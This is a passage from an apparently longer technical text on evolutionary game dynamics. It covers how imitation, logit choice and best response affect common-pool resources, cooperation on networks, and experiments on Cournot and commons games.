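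| Follow a gold rush: gain from heavy use when it is full and others use it heavily | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |

### What imitators do to a changing stock

In the collapse example, the gain from holding back instead of using the resource heavily is

g = (1 − n)(2x − 0.5) − n(0.25 + 0.25x).

If fewer than 25% of people hold back, g is negative whatever the stock. Imitators then keep giving up restraint, the stock shrinks, and the shortage never makes restraint worthwhile again. As Paarporn (2023) recounts in *The madness of people*, Weitz and colleagues showed that this happens from almost any starting point when θ is below 1, leading an environmental movement brings a loss, and following one brings a gain larger than that loss.

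In the other two examples, the first people to hold back from a depleted resource do better than heavy users, so others start to hold back too. The gain from holding back is g = 2 − x − 3n in the example with a lasting stock and g = 1 + x − 3n in the one with cycles. Both have a resting point where half the people hold back and the stock is half full. If a few more people than usual hold back near this point in the example with a lasting stock, holding back becomes less attractive to others, and the population spirals back to the resting point. In the example with cycles, holding back becomes more attractive, so restraint spreads further and the stock grows until heavy use gives the higher payoff. Each swing past the resting point is then larger than the last.

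In general, the outcome depends on whether the product of the two gains from following is larger than the product of the two gains from leading. In the cycles example, these products are 2 × 2 = 4 and 1 × 1 = 1. When leading an environmental movement pays and the product for following is larger, the population approaches a path along the edges of the range. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (2026) gives the same condition. If the product for leading is larger, the stock settles. If the two are equal, the population circles the resting point on a closed loop that depends on where it started. If it pays to be the first to hold back but not to join many others, the population moves toward a mixture of both kinds of user when the resource is exhausted, as in the snowdrift game. The stock then recovers only if more than 1/(1 + θ) of that mixture hold back.

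Weitz and colleagues' "oscillating tragedy" is the path along the edges. Almost everybody uses a full resource heavily until little is left, then almost everybody holds back until it is full again. In the cycles example, once the loops run close to the edges, each takes about four times as long as the last, because the ratio of the two products is four. The smallest share that either kind of user falls to is roughly raised to the fourth power with each loop, so one in a hundred becomes about one in a hundred million. No village has enough people for a share that small, so in practice one kind of user disappears, and imitators cannot bring it back. The stock is lost for good if the last person who holds back switches to heavy use, but it stays full if the last heavy user starts holding back.

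The cycles depend on the delay between use and its effect. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1, and defecting against a cooperator 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. When the resource is exhausted, the payoffs of the two options trade places, which gives

g = (1 − 2n)(1 + x).

Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, set the quality of the environment, n, equal to the current share of cooperators, x. From any mixed starting population, half the population ends up cooperating. Chen, Guan and Wu (2026) use the same payoffs in *Fluctuating resource availability stabilizes coexistence beyond the oscillatory tragedy of the commons*, but their resource stock takes time to change. With θ = 1, their population of imitators cycles around the same equilibrium forever.

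### Logit choice where imitation ends in collapse

Paarporn kept the model and numbers from the collapse example, with ε = 0.5, but replaced imitation with logit choice. The share of people who hold back now follows x' = 1/(1 + e^(−βg)) − x, where β is the rationality parameter.

The stock can rest between 0 and 1 only if exactly 5/9 of the population (55.6%) hold back. Logit choosers do so in that proportion when the odds of holding back are 5 to 4, so e^(βg) must be 1.25 and g must be 0.223/β. When 5/9 of people hold back, the payoff formula simplifies to g = 0.611 − n. The steady stock is therefore

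n = 0.611 − 0.223/β,

which is positive only if β is above 0.365. Imitators have a resting point too, at n = 0.611, but they drift away from it. Logit choosers keep slightly less than that because errors pull them towards an even split, which is below 5/9. A scarcer resource has to make up the difference by making restraint pay a little more.

The table shows what happens as people choose more accurately. The second column expresses β as the probability that a person picks the worse option when its payoff is 0.5 lower.

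| β | Chance of the worse option at a gap of 0.5 | Outcome | Share who hold back | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 48% | Collapse | 53% | 0 |
| 1 | 38% | Steady | 55.6% | 0.39 |
| 5 | 8% | Steady | 55.6% | 0.57 |
| 6 | 5% | Cycles | 55.6% on average | Rises and falls |
| 7.75 | 2% | Cycles or collapse, depending on the start | | |
| 8 | 2% | Collapse | 3% | 0 |

Below β = 0.365 people choose almost at random. More than half of them hold back, but slightly too few to sustain the resource. Between 0.365 and 5.68 the stock settles at a steady level, which is higher when people choose more accurately. Between 5.68 and about 7.84 Paarporn's simulations show cycles. An average of 55.6% of people still hold back over each cycle, because the stock ends the cycle where it began. Above 7.84 the resource collapses from every starting point that Paarporn tried. There is also a steady range at values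 of θ other than 0.8. If people who hold back restore the resource at only half the rate at which heavy users wear it down, two thirds of the population must hold back to sustain it, and the same calculation gives a steady stock for β between 0.83 and 6.5.

### Why errors protect the stock

To see why the resting point is stable for some values of β, suppose that something disturbs it slightly. Let u be the surplus of people who hold back and v the surplus of stock. For imitators, small surpluses change according to

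u' = 0.154u − 0.247v
v' = 0.214u,

and for logit choosers the first line becomes

u' = (0.154β − 0.876)u − 0.247βv.

The four coefficients of such a pair of equations form the stability matrix. A larger stock discourages restraint, and more restraint builds up the stock, so the two surpluses rise and fall in turn, tracing a spiral. The spiral shrinks if the coefficient of u in the first line is negative and grows if it is positive. Here the stock does not affect its own rate of change, so any damping must come from people's behaviour.

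Imitators supply no damping. Their coefficient is positive because restraint near this resting point encourages more restraint, as in a stag hunt. Logit choosers respond to the same encouragement, but the "− x" in their equation adds a term of −1. People who reconsider choose regardless of what they did before, so any surplus of restraint that payoffs do not justify disappears at the rate at which people reconsider. The logit coefficient is −0.876 instead of −1 because the steady stock is lower than the imitators' 0.611, and scarcity slightly strengthens the encouragement.

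At β = 5 the coefficient is −0.10, and a disturbance dies out. At β = 6 it is +0.05, and a disturbance grows, because more accurate choosers respond more strongly to each other's restraint while the term of −1 stays the same. The coefficient is zero at β = 5.68. This threshold does not depend on ε, the speed of the resource.

Errors also let a population recover after it has moved far from the resting point. Suppose the resource is almost exhausted and only 20% of people hold back. Holding back then has a payoff 0.1 lower than heavy use, so imitators abandon it. But among logit choosers with β = 5, 38% of those who reconsider choose to hold back. The share holding back rises past 25%, restraint then has the higher payoff, and the stock recovers.

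This way of escaping collapse disappears as people make fewer errors. In this example, people with an exhausted resource play a stag hunt, so logit choice goes from one resting point to three as β grows, as Gavin and colleagues proved. Here the change happens at β ≈ 7.18. Above that value, a population with an exhausted resource and few people holding back stays in that state. Collapse and cycles are then both possible until the cycles disappear near β = 7.84. At β = 8, errors can no longer revive restraint on an exhausted resource if fewer than about 13% of people hold back.

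In the limiting case of best response, everyone who reconsiders switches to whichever option pays more. Suppose that 90% of people hold back and the stock is at 0.9. Heavy use pays more, so after 1.28 periods only 25% still hold back, while the stock has fallen only to 0.895. From then on, restraint pays less than heavy use at every level of the stock, and the resource runs out. If the stock starts low and enough people hold back for restraint to pay, everybody soon does the same and the resource recovers, but at most to about 0.75. Heavy use then pays more again, people switch back to it, and the resource runs out. In this example, selfish people who choose without error therefore destroy the resource, just as imitators do.

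Paarporn proves that the steady state exists and is stable against small disturbances for β between 0.365 and 5.68, and that it loses stability at 5.68. Paarporn also proves that the collapsed state is stable against small disturbances once β is high enough. Below 0.365 there is no steady state for a cycle to go round, so collapse is certain. Only simulations support the claims that the cycles are stable, that they vanish near 7.84, and that the population then collapses from any starting point. In 2025 Gavin, Cao and Paarporn submitted a further paper on boundedly rational users of such a resource, *Learning to Avoid Tragedies*, to a journal.

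### Other ways to steady the stock

Logit choosers are not the only ones who can supply the missing damping. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, studied imitators who sometimes switch at random. If each kind of user switches to the other at rate μ, the equation becomes

x' = x(1 − x)g + μ(1 − 2x).

The extra term pushes the population towards an even split. In the example with growing cycles, the coefficient of u is 0.25 for plain imitators and 0.25 − 2μ for imitators who experiment, so the steady state is stable if μ is above 0.125. Gong and colleagues prove that there are no cycles when μ is 0.125 or more, and that when μ is smaller, the population settles into a cycle of fixed size from almost any starting point. As long as random switching is not too rare, neither the stock nor either kind of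 user comes close to vanishing during this cycle.

Their proofs assume that all four incentives are positive, which excludes the collapse example. But the calculation for small disturbances still applies there and gives a coefficient of 0.154 − 1.8μ, so random switching at a rate μ above about 0.086 stabilises a stock that plain imitators would destroy. That rate is high compared with copying, which changes x by only 0.06 per unit of time with an even split and a payoff gap of 0.25. Still, the stabilising effect comes from random switching, which people can do without knowing the payoff formula.

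Gong and colleagues also show that paying people to hold back can lead to a steady, high stock. In the cycles example, a payment of 0.6 raises the stock at the resting point from 0.5 to 0.7 but leaves the coefficient of u unchanged, so plain imitators still spiral away from that point. The first person to defect when the stock is full gains 1, so a payment above 1 makes it possible for plain imitators to keep the stock full, with everybody holding back.

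The resource can also provide damping. In Weitz and colleagues' model it changes only because of what people do. Tilman and colleagues considered resources that regrow, such as a fish stock, and pollutants that decay. Suppose a fish stock grows by up to 50% a year. If everybody fishes hard, boats catch 40% of the fish each year and the stock settles at 20% of its natural maximum. If everybody holds back, boats catch 10% and the stock settles at 80%. Tilman and colleagues set n = 0 at the lower level and n = 1 at the higher one, so the worst outcome in their model is a poor fishery that still contains fish.

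For a pollutant, their equation for environmental quality reduces to n' = ε(x − n). The stock moves towards a level set by current behaviour instead of drifting to one extreme, so any surplus shrinks by itself at rate ε. When both behaviour and the stock are damped, the sum of the coefficient of u for behaviour and the coefficient of v for the stock must be negative. The table gives this sum for the cycles example.

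| How people revise | The resource | Sum of the two coefficients | Steady if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Changes only with use | 0.25 | Never |
| Imitation with random switching at rate μ | Changes only with use | 0.25 − 2μ | μ > 0.125 |
| Logit choice | Changes only with use | 0.25β − 1 | β < 4 |
| Imitation | Returns to a level set by use, at rate ε | 0.25 − ε | ε > 0.25 |

In Tilman and colleagues' model, the environment cycles only if it responds slowly enough. When leading is advantageous in both an environmental movement and a gold rush, cycles occur only if both gains from following are positive, the product of those gains exceeds the product of the gains from leading, and ε is below a critical value. If leading is advantageous in neither, everybody ends up holding back or everybody ends up using the resource heavily, depending on where the population started. Tilman and colleagues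 treat the model of Weitz and colleagues as a limiting special case.

Chen, Guan and Wu propose that random variation in the weather can be a source of stability. Temperature and humidity affect how much of a resource people can get at, even if the amount that exists stays the same. Fish traps, for example, catch more or less depending on the temperature of the water. In their model, this variation adds a push towards an even split between strategies, although it is as likely to help as to harm. This happens because of how individuals respond to payoff gaps. Suppose that 80% of people cooperate and that the chance of the next newcomer being a cooperator is also 80%. A shock that favours cooperation might raise this chance to 92%, while an equally large shock against it might lower it to 60%. The average is 76%, so shocks that cancel out in payoffs still favour the less common strategy.

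Any amount of variation stabilises the resting point if the population would otherwise circle it on closed loops. If the population would otherwise follow the path along the edges, stabilising the resting point takes much more variation. In the paper's example of this kind with θ = 1, the standard deviation of availability has to exceed 0.68, on a scale where the whole range from exhausted to full is 1. Availability would then be below zero or above the maximum almost half the time, which is possible in the model but not in a real lake or pasture. In the paper's simulations of 40,000 individuals, variation also reduced the swings.

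### Rules based on satisfaction and experience

People can also revise their behaviour without comparing themselves with others. Under an aspiration rule, each person has a payoff they consider good enough and becomes more likely to change strategy the further their own payoff falls below it. Arefin and Tanimoto (2021) found that this rule and imitation lead to different evolutionary outcomes in feedback-evolving games.

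Adding the same amount to everybody's payoff makes no difference to imitators or logit choosers, who respond only to payoff gaps, but it changes how many people with aspirations are satisfied. If an exhausted resource leaves everyone far below what they consider good enough, heavy users and people who hold back switch at about the same high rate, and the population moves towards an even split. In the collapse example, half the population is too few, because 55.6% must hold back for the resource to recover. But if people who hold back restored the resource at 1.5 times the rate at which heavy users wear it down, 40% would be enough, and this switching would revive a resource that imitators would leave exhausted.

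Sun and Hilker (2020) compared replicator and logit dynamics in a model of shallow lakes, where people discharge pollutants that make the water murky. In a talk on the model, *Comparison between best-response dynamics and replicator dynamics*, Hilker (2021) reported that the choice between the two can change the number of resting points, whether several are stable at once, and the kind of cycles that occur. The differences grow as people choose less accurately. Hilker also described the replicator equation as the limit of logit choice when rationality is infinite. The logit equation actually approaches the best-response equation, but its resting points with both kinds of user present do approach those of the replicator equation. In Paarporn's example, the steady stock approaches the imitators' 0.611 as β grows.

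Logit choosers in Paarporn's model know the current payoff of each option. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (Wang, Hua and Liu, 2026) studies learners on a network who must estimate these payoffs from experience. Each learner updates only the estimate for the option just used and applies the logit formula to its estimates. If the resource changes quickly, it can reach zero or its maximum before the estimates catch up. It then stays there because its rate of change is proportional to n(1 − n), which is zero at both limits. A slower resource gives the learners time to respond. Fast environmental change has the opposite effect in Tilman and colleagues' model, where the resource has a level of its own to return to.

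## Neighbours on a network

Farmers deal mainly with the few neighbours whose fields border their own, and mainly see those neighbours' harvests. If people both play with and copy the same few neighbours, cooperators can end up next to other cooperators. Copying can then preserve cooperation that selfish calculation would destroy. The opposite happened among the eight users of the commons.

### How a block of cooperators grows

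Suppose each square on a large sheet of graph paper is a person with eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. A cooperator gives up 1 point for each neighbour, or 8 in total, and each neighbour gains 6. A defector gives up nothing. Any two neighbours therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. Both gain 5 if they cooperate, while a lone defector gains 6 and a lone cooperator loses 1.

Let everyone defect except for a block of three by three cooperators. Each person then copies the highest earner among themselves and their neighbours.

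| Position | Number of people | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff | Highest payoff in view | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the block | 1 | 8 | 40 | 40 (cooperator) | Cooperate |
| Middle of a side | 4 | 5 | 22 | 40 (cooperator) | Cooperate |
| Corner of the block | 4 | 3 | 10 | 40 (cooperator) | Cooperate |
| Outside, facing the middle of a side | 4 | 3 | 18 | 22 (cooperator) | Cooperate |
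| Outside, facing the end of a side | 8 | 2 | 12 | 22 (cooperator) | Cooperate |
| Outside, diagonal to a corner | 4 | 1 | 6 | 12 (defector) | Defect |

The block grows from 9 cooperators to 21, and then to 37. Its members earn 18.7 on average, while the 16 defectors around it earn 12, because most of what the cooperators give stays inside the block. A two-by-two block is too small to survive. Each cooperator in it earns 10 and sees a defector who earns 12, so all four defect in the next round.

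The result also depends on people comparing total earnings. A cooperator in the middle of a side earns 22 and the defector opposite earns 18, but in the game between those two the defector gains 6 and the cooperator loses 1. People who looked only at that game would copy the defector. *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and Campigotto, 2021) studies people who copy the opponent they have just played, with a probability that depends on the difference in payoffs. Under this rule, matching cooperators with one another does not help cooperation.

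### Which copying rule each classic result needs

Nowak and May started this line of research in 1992 with *Evolutionary Games and Spatial Chaos*. In their game, two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator earns T, which lies between 1 and 2, and all other payoffs are about 0. In an unstructured population of imitators, cooperation dies out for any T above 1. On Nowak and May's grid, where players copied the highest earner in their neighbourhood, cooperators survived in clusters. With eight neighbours, a cooperator on the straight edge of a cluster earns 5 and the defector opposite earns 3T, so the cooperators advance if T is below 1.67.

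Huberman and Glance objected in 1993 that the result relied on everyone revising at the same time. When people revised one at a time, cooperation disappeared in one of the games. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, repeated the comparison for a wide range of two-person games. Timing made little difference in most of them, but it mattered in a small region that includes Huberman and Glance's game.

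The copying rule mattered much more. With six or eight neighbours, grids raised cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas considerably if people copied the highest earner. This benefit almost disappeared under the other copying rules that Roca and colleagues tried, including proportional imitation and the Fermi rule. A likely reason is that those rules leave clusters of cooperators with ragged edges. In the example above, a defector in a notch with five cooperating neighbours earns 30, while a cooperator on a spur with three earns 10.

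Cooperation also depends on the structure of the network. The clustering coefficient is the probability that two neighbours of the same person are also neighbours of each other. It is 3/7 on the grid with eight neighbours and zero on the grid with four. Roca and colleagues found that the four-neighbour grid supports cooperation only slightly more than a random network with the same number of links.

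Cooperation can also spread among people who copy the action with the highest average payoff. Suppose people stand in a ring, and each cooperator pays a total of 0.4 to give 1 to each of their two neighbours. At the end of a long row of cooperators, the last one earns 0.6 and the next one in earns 1.6, an average of 1.1. The defector beside the row earns 1, so the last cooperator does not switch. That defector compares the last cooperator's 0.6 with the average of 0.5 earned by themselves and the next defector, and starts to cooperate. Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked (1998), in *Altruists, Egoists, and Hooligans in a Local Interaction Model*, showed that altruists can survive in this way when people imitate high earners and interact only with neighbours. The altruists have to stand together so that most of the benefits go to other altruists. According to the abstract of an earlier version, altruism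 cannot survive among rational best responders.

In 2006 Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues published a rule for large networks in which everyone has k neighbours. If a cooperator pays c per neighbour to give each one b, cooperation spreads when b/c is greater than k. The rule assumes that a person who revises their strategy copies a neighbour with a probability proportional to that neighbour's payoff, and that payoffs only weakly influence behaviour.

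Ohtsuki and Nowak showed that such a population behaves like an unstructured one playing a slightly different game. A cooperator who meets a defector receives a bonus, and the defector loses the same amount. From the formulas that Roca and colleagues reproduce, the bonus is

[kb − (k + 2)c] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)].

Cooperating becomes the better choice once the bonus exceeds the cost c, which happens exactly when b > kc. With four neighbours (k = 4) and c = 1, the bonus is 0.6 if b = 3, 1 if b = 4 and 1.4 if b = 5.

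The minimum benefit needed for cooperation depends on the rule. The table gives this threshold when each person has eight neighbours and pays 1 for each of them.

| How people revise | Benefit needed |
|---|---|
| Copy the highest earner in view (straight edge on a grid) | More than 4 |
| Copy a neighbour in proportion to payoff | More than 8 |
| The same, but one's own action is also a candidate | More than 10 |
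| Compare with one random neighbour, as under a weak Fermi rule | No benefit is enough |
| Best response | No benefit is enough |

The block of cooperators in the first example grew at b = 6, so copying the highest earner can spread cooperation where best response and logit choice would not.

### Why best responders ignore the cluster

The high payoffs inside a block of cooperators come from the neighbours' cooperation, which a best responder takes as given. A cooperator in the middle of the block earns 40 and would earn 48 by defecting. Cooperators gain 8 by defecting anywhere on the network, so if everyone in the block revises, the block vanishes in one round. Logit choosers cooperate with the same small probability, 1/(1 + e^(8β)), inside and outside the block.

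Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, simulated best response on grids, random networks and networks in which a few people have very many links. When half the population cooperated at the start, the network made practically no difference in any of the two-person games they studied. This is unsurprising in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always the best reply.

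In snowdrift games, by contrast, the best reply depends on what the neighbours do. In the earlier version, shovelling pays 3 if the other driver helps and 2 if not, while waiting pays 4 or 0. If a driver plays with four neighbours and j of them shovel, shovelling earns 8 + j and waiting earns 4j. Drivers therefore shovel if at most two neighbours do. They can settle into a checkerboard, where each driver who shovels has four neighbours who wait, and vice versa. Half of them then shovel, compared with two thirds in an unstructured population. In any arrangement where nobody wants to switch, between 43% and 67% of drivers shovel, which follows from counting the links between the two kinds of driver.

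If shovelling alone is barely better than staying stuck, hardly anyone shovels in an unstructured population. On the grid, a driver with no shovelling neighbour still starts to shovel, so at least a fifth of drivers end up shovelling. The grid can therefore reduce cooperation among best responders when cooperation is easy and increase it when cooperation is hard. Sysi-Aho and colleagues found this pattern in 2005, a year after Hauert and Doebeli reported that the grid mostly reduces cooperation among proportional imitators. Roca and colleagues reproduced both results. Averaged over all the snowdrift games they simulated, best responders cooperated as much on the grid as in an unstructured population.

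The outcome of a stag hunt depends on the starting mix. In the earlier example, hunting stag is better if more than 40% of the others do it, which means at least four of eight neighbours. Along a straight edge between the two groups, a hare hunter has three stag-hunting neighbours and a stag hunter has five, so neither switches. But at a kink in the edge, a hare hunter has four, so it switches and the kink moves along. Stag hunting can thus spread from a few large clusters even if fewer than 40% hunt stag at the start. In one such game, Roca and colleagues started with a third of the people cooperating, too few for cooperation to win in an unstructured population. In some runs cooperation took over the whole grid, and in others the clusters stopped growing, though this became rare on large grids. If stag hunting is better only when more than half of the neighbours do it, hare hunting can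 spread in the same way, and cooperation can die out on a grid when it would survive in an unstructured population.

*Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas* (Takesue, 2026) studies a snowdrift game in which drivers can shovel, leave the shovelling to the other driver, or get home alone by taxi. Shovelling costs c each if both drivers do it and 2c if only one does, and the taxi costs something in between. If getting home is worth b and exactly one of a driver's k neighbours shovels, shovelling is the best reply only if b exceeds (2k − 1)c/(k − 1) and the taxi costs more than (2k − 1)c/k. These thresholds are 3c and 1.5c with two neighbours, and 2.14c and 1.88c with eight. Having fewer neighbours therefore helps cooperation survive against a cheaper taxi, but only if getting home is worth more. In most of Takesue's simulations, the mix of strategies changed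 near these thresholds. Under imitation, by contrast, an earlier study found that networks widen the range of conditions in which cooperators persist.

### A harvested resource on a network

Networks do not always favour copying. Farahbakhsh, Bauch and Anand, in *Best response dynamics improve sustainability and equity outcomes in common-pool resources problems*, compared copying with best response for a resource that regrows and shrinks with use. Their model, detailed in Farahbakhsh (2021), *Modeling human-coupled common pool resource systems with techniques in evolutionary game theory*, has 225 people who harvest the same stock. They have four neighbours each on average and are placed on a grid or on one of three other kinds of network. Cooperators take less than an equal share, and defectors take an equal share or more. Cooperators also punish the defectors they are linked to, which slightly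 lowers their own payoff, and the punishment grows as the stock shrinks.

With the model's baseline values, if R is the stock as a fraction of its maximum, a cooperator earns

0.3R − 0.02 × (defecting neighbours) × (1 − R)

and a defector earns

1.4R − 0.2 × (cooperating neighbours) × (1 − R).

The stock can last only if more than 45% of people cooperate. When the stock is large, cooperators earn less than defectors. At R = 0.5, someone with two cooperating and two defecting neighbours earns 0.13 by cooperating and 0.50 by defecting. At R = 0.1, the same person loses 0.006 by cooperating and 0.22 by defecting.

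One randomly chosen person revises in each round. Imitators copy the neighbour with the highest total earnings since the start, if that neighbour has earned more than they have. Best responders work out what the other strategy would earn in the next round and switch if this exceeds their own average so far. Unlike best response as defined earlier, this rule means that a person who did well in the past can stick with a strategy that has become the worse one. Once behaviour settles, one random person changes strategy, and the process starts again, up to 100 times. The simulations covered 450 parameter combinations for each kind of network, with 50 networks for each.

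Farahbakhsh measured sustainability as the share of runs in which the stock did not collapse. It was higher under best response than under imitation on every kind of network, but the differences were not statistically significant. Best response did lead to significantly more cooperators and a significantly larger stock. Inequality in total earnings, measured by the Gini index, was much lower under best response, and no best responders ended up in debt, while some imitators did. The type of network had little effect on average cooperation or on the stock.

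Farahbakhsh and colleagues propose two causes. One is clustering, which in this model protects defectors. At R = 0.1, a defector among four defectors goes unpunished and earns 0.14, while a cooperator in the same position would lose 0.042. The defector stays rich, so its neighbours keep copying its strategy even if cooperators punish them. In networks where a few people have many links, one well-connected defector can hold together a large group of defectors in this way.

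The second cause is delay. An imitator judges a strategy by its past earnings, even if the stock has since shrunk. Suppose a defector earns 1.4 and a cooperator earns 0.3 in one round with a full stock. The stock then falls to 0.1, and each has one neighbour of the other kind. The defector now loses 0.04 per round while the cooperator gains 0.012, but the defector's total stays ahead for another 21 rounds. Best responders also consider their past earnings, but they use the current stock to work out what the alternative would earn.

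Whether local copying helps depends on whether neighbours receive most of the benefit of a cooperative act, which explains the difference from the prisoner's dilemma. In that game cooperators helped only their neighbours, so a block of cooperators kept most of the gains. In the harvesting model all 225 people share the larger stock that restraint produces, so a cooperator surrounded by cooperators gains no more from it than a distant defector. Only the punishment is local, and defectors avoid it by clustering. Best responders also have a reason to cooperate that they lack in the prisoner's dilemma, because holding back is sometimes the better reply when the stock is low and neighbours punish.

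Imitation can also lead to poor outcomes on networks without a changing resource. *Dynamics to Equilibrium in Network Games* (Cimini, Castellano and Sánchez, 2015) reports that imitators failed to reach Nash equilibria and ended in states with very low welfare.

### What people on networks do

Experiments can test whether people follow the revision rules these models assume. The two largest experiments in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their network neighbours, published in 2010 and 2012, found that the network had no influence on the final level of cooperation. Participants seemed to respond more to what their neighbours did than to what they earned. Those who had cooperated in the last round were more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. Those who had defected cooperated with roughly the same probability whatever their neighbours did.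 Researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation.

Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, asked which learning rule could produce this pattern. They simulated 1,000 moody conditional cooperators who differed in these probabilities and could revise them after each round. Under imitation, the final level of cooperation depended on the network and was often zero. Usually one set of probabilities took over, but which one differed from run to run. Best responders always ended up defecting. Neither imitation nor best response matched the experimental results.

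Reinforcement learning did, in a version where people judge their own payoffs against an aspiration level. In the simulated game, mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0. With an aspiration of 0.5, defectors among defectors earn less than they aspire to and become more likely to cooperate. For example, someone who has defected twice in a row and has a 0.40 probability of cooperating moves to 0.43 after such a round. Cooperation settled at about 30% on every network, and the probabilities of cooperating settled near those measured in the experiments. With aspirations that adapt to experience, cooperation was about 20%. Cimini and Sánchez compared their simulations only with averages over all participants, and the data were too noisy to establish how each individual learned.

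People may still copy when they can see what others earn. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, had 144 people play 50 rounds on grids of 16, with four neighbours each. Participants saw their neighbours' choices in nine sessions, and in five of these they also saw their neighbours' earnings. Those who saw earnings were more likely to switch when a neighbour earned more, and the effect grew with the gap in earnings. Grujić and Lenaerts warn that an emotional reaction to inequality could produce the same pattern.

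This copying did not increase cooperation, which started at 50% in both treatments and fell to about 30% after ten rounds. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators, so people who copied success mostly copied defection. Cooperating gave each neighbour 5 at a cost of 1, which satisfies the b/c > k rule for four neighbours. Based on earlier work by Rand and colleagues, Grujić and Lenaerts expected 45% to 60% cooperation under this condition. But the rule holds for large networks. For N people on a symmetric grid, the threshold is (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), which is 7 for 16 people with four neighbours each, above the experiment's ratio of 5. The experiment is therefore a weak test of the rule in large networks. An earlier, larger experiment also satisfied the simple rule, and its participants cooperated little.

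### Learning instead of copying on a grid

Many recent simulations replace copying with reinforcement learning. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, cite an experiment in which imitation could account for about 62% of strategic choices, which leaves 38% unexplained. Most of the work they review uses Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a score for each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest score. After each round, the score of the chosen action becomes

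(1 − α) × old score + α × (payoff + γ × best score available next),

where α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and γ how much future payoffs count.

When two such learners play a prisoner's dilemma, they cooperate often if α is low and γ is high, so that they value both past experience and the future. They repeat what worked and change what did not. If they forget quickly or care little about the future, defection usually takes over. Cooperation between them does not need clusters, because each learner's present choice affects what the partner does later.

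On grids, location can matter again. Zheng and colleagues report that neighbours support cooperation among such learners only if the neighbours they play with overlap with those they learn from. In public-goods games on a grid, Q-learners who could see how many of their neighbours cooperated began to cooperate at a substantially lower return on contributions, r/n, than players who copied under the Fermi rule. Adding the option to stay out lowered the necessary return further. In another public-goods model where learners also see what others do, cooperation rises in two jumps as the return increases. Cooperators and defectors form a chessboard-like pattern, as in the snowdrift game under best response, and this pattern helps the first jump but hinders the second. Many other models let learners see only their own previous action, although people in the network experiments clearly responded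 to their neighbours.

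## Experiments on commons and market games

Theory predicts that people in a small group will overuse a commons more if they can see what their rivals earn. Most experiments that test this prediction use a Cournot market, which has the same payoff formula as a commons because each extra unit lowers the price for every firm. Collusion, in which firms jointly produce less, corresponds to restraint on a shared pasture. A computer buys whatever the firms produce, so no participants act as customers. People might still behave differently if they think they are running firms, but several of the experiments mention neither firms nor pastures.

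### Seeing rivals or counterparts

Apesteguia and colleagues tested their theorem about reference groups with 162 students in Bonn, who played 60 rounds in groups of three. As in the theorem, each group contained one person in each of three fixed roles, and the groups changed in every round. The students chose one of five letters, which stood for 20 (the efficient level), 23, 30 (the Nash level), 36 and 40 units (the competitive level). They did not know that the payoff was x(120 − X), only that it depended on their own choice and those of the two others, by a rule that never changed.

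After each round, a third of the students saw what their two rivals had chosen and earned. Another third saw the same for their counterparts, the two people who had the same role in other groups. The rest saw both. The table compares the students' choices with those of the simulated imitators described earlier.

| What players saw | Simulated imitators | Students, all rounds | Students, last 30 rounds | Choices they had just seen | Choices that matched the top earner's |
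|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | 37.7 | 32.96 | 33.57 | 66.5% | 59.3% |
| Rivals and counterparts | 33.6 | 31.71 | 32.31 | 73.1% | 55.4% |
| Counterparts | 30.3 | 30.32 | 30.71 | 58.3% | 48.2% |

The three averages come in the predicted order, and the differences between them are statistically significant. But the effect is much smaller than in the simulation, with students who saw their rivals exceeding the Nash level by about 3 units, compared with 7.7 for the simulated imitators. Even so, the extra use reduced earnings. Three players who each choose 32.96 earn 696 apiece, compared with 900 at the Nash level and 1,200 at the efficient level.

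The students who saw only counterparts came closest to the theory, but picking letters at random would also come close, with an average of 29.8 units. The variance of an individual's choices in this condition averaged 54, compared with 57 for random picks. Seeing counterparts did not push use upwards, but the averages do not show that these students found the Nash equilibrium.

The fifth column of the table counts every choice that matched one the player had seen in the previous round, including their own. Between 27% and 42% of choices do not fit even this loose definition of copying. The last column gives a stricter measure, the share of choices that matched the highest-paying action the player had seen. Simulated players who picked letters at random, with the same overall frequencies as the students, matched it 35% of the time. About a tenth of the students matched it in more than 80%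 of their choices, so only a few were almost pure imitators.

Students were more likely to switch to the top earner's action when that person was further ahead of them, as in Schlag's proportional rule. They also copied rivals more readily than counterparts, which is surprising because a counterpart's earnings are the better guide, especially since the students did not know that the payoff rule treated all roles alike. Of the 54 who saw both, 30 said their rivals' payoffs had influenced them and 19 said their counterparts' had. Apesteguia and colleagues suggest copying may appeal more to people competing directly with whoever is ahead. If so, these results mix imitation with a wish not to fall behind, as do the results of their later experiment with a bonus for one player.

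According to Apesteguia and colleagues, earlier market experiments by Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1999 and 2000) and by Offerman and colleagues supported Vega-Redondo's prediction. Most of these experiments ran for about 50 rounds, which researchers then considered long.

### Showing earnings in a commons

Villena and Zecchetto tested the effect of visible earnings in a commons. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier examples with eight users, where the efficient level is 9 units each, the Nash level is 16 and the open-access level is 18. In 2004, 48 business and economics students in Concepción, Chile, played the game in six groups of eight for 20 rounds. In each round, each student divided 30 tokens between the commons and a private market with a fixed return. Unlike the students in Bonn, they knew the payoff formula and could work out their best reply, though without a calculator.

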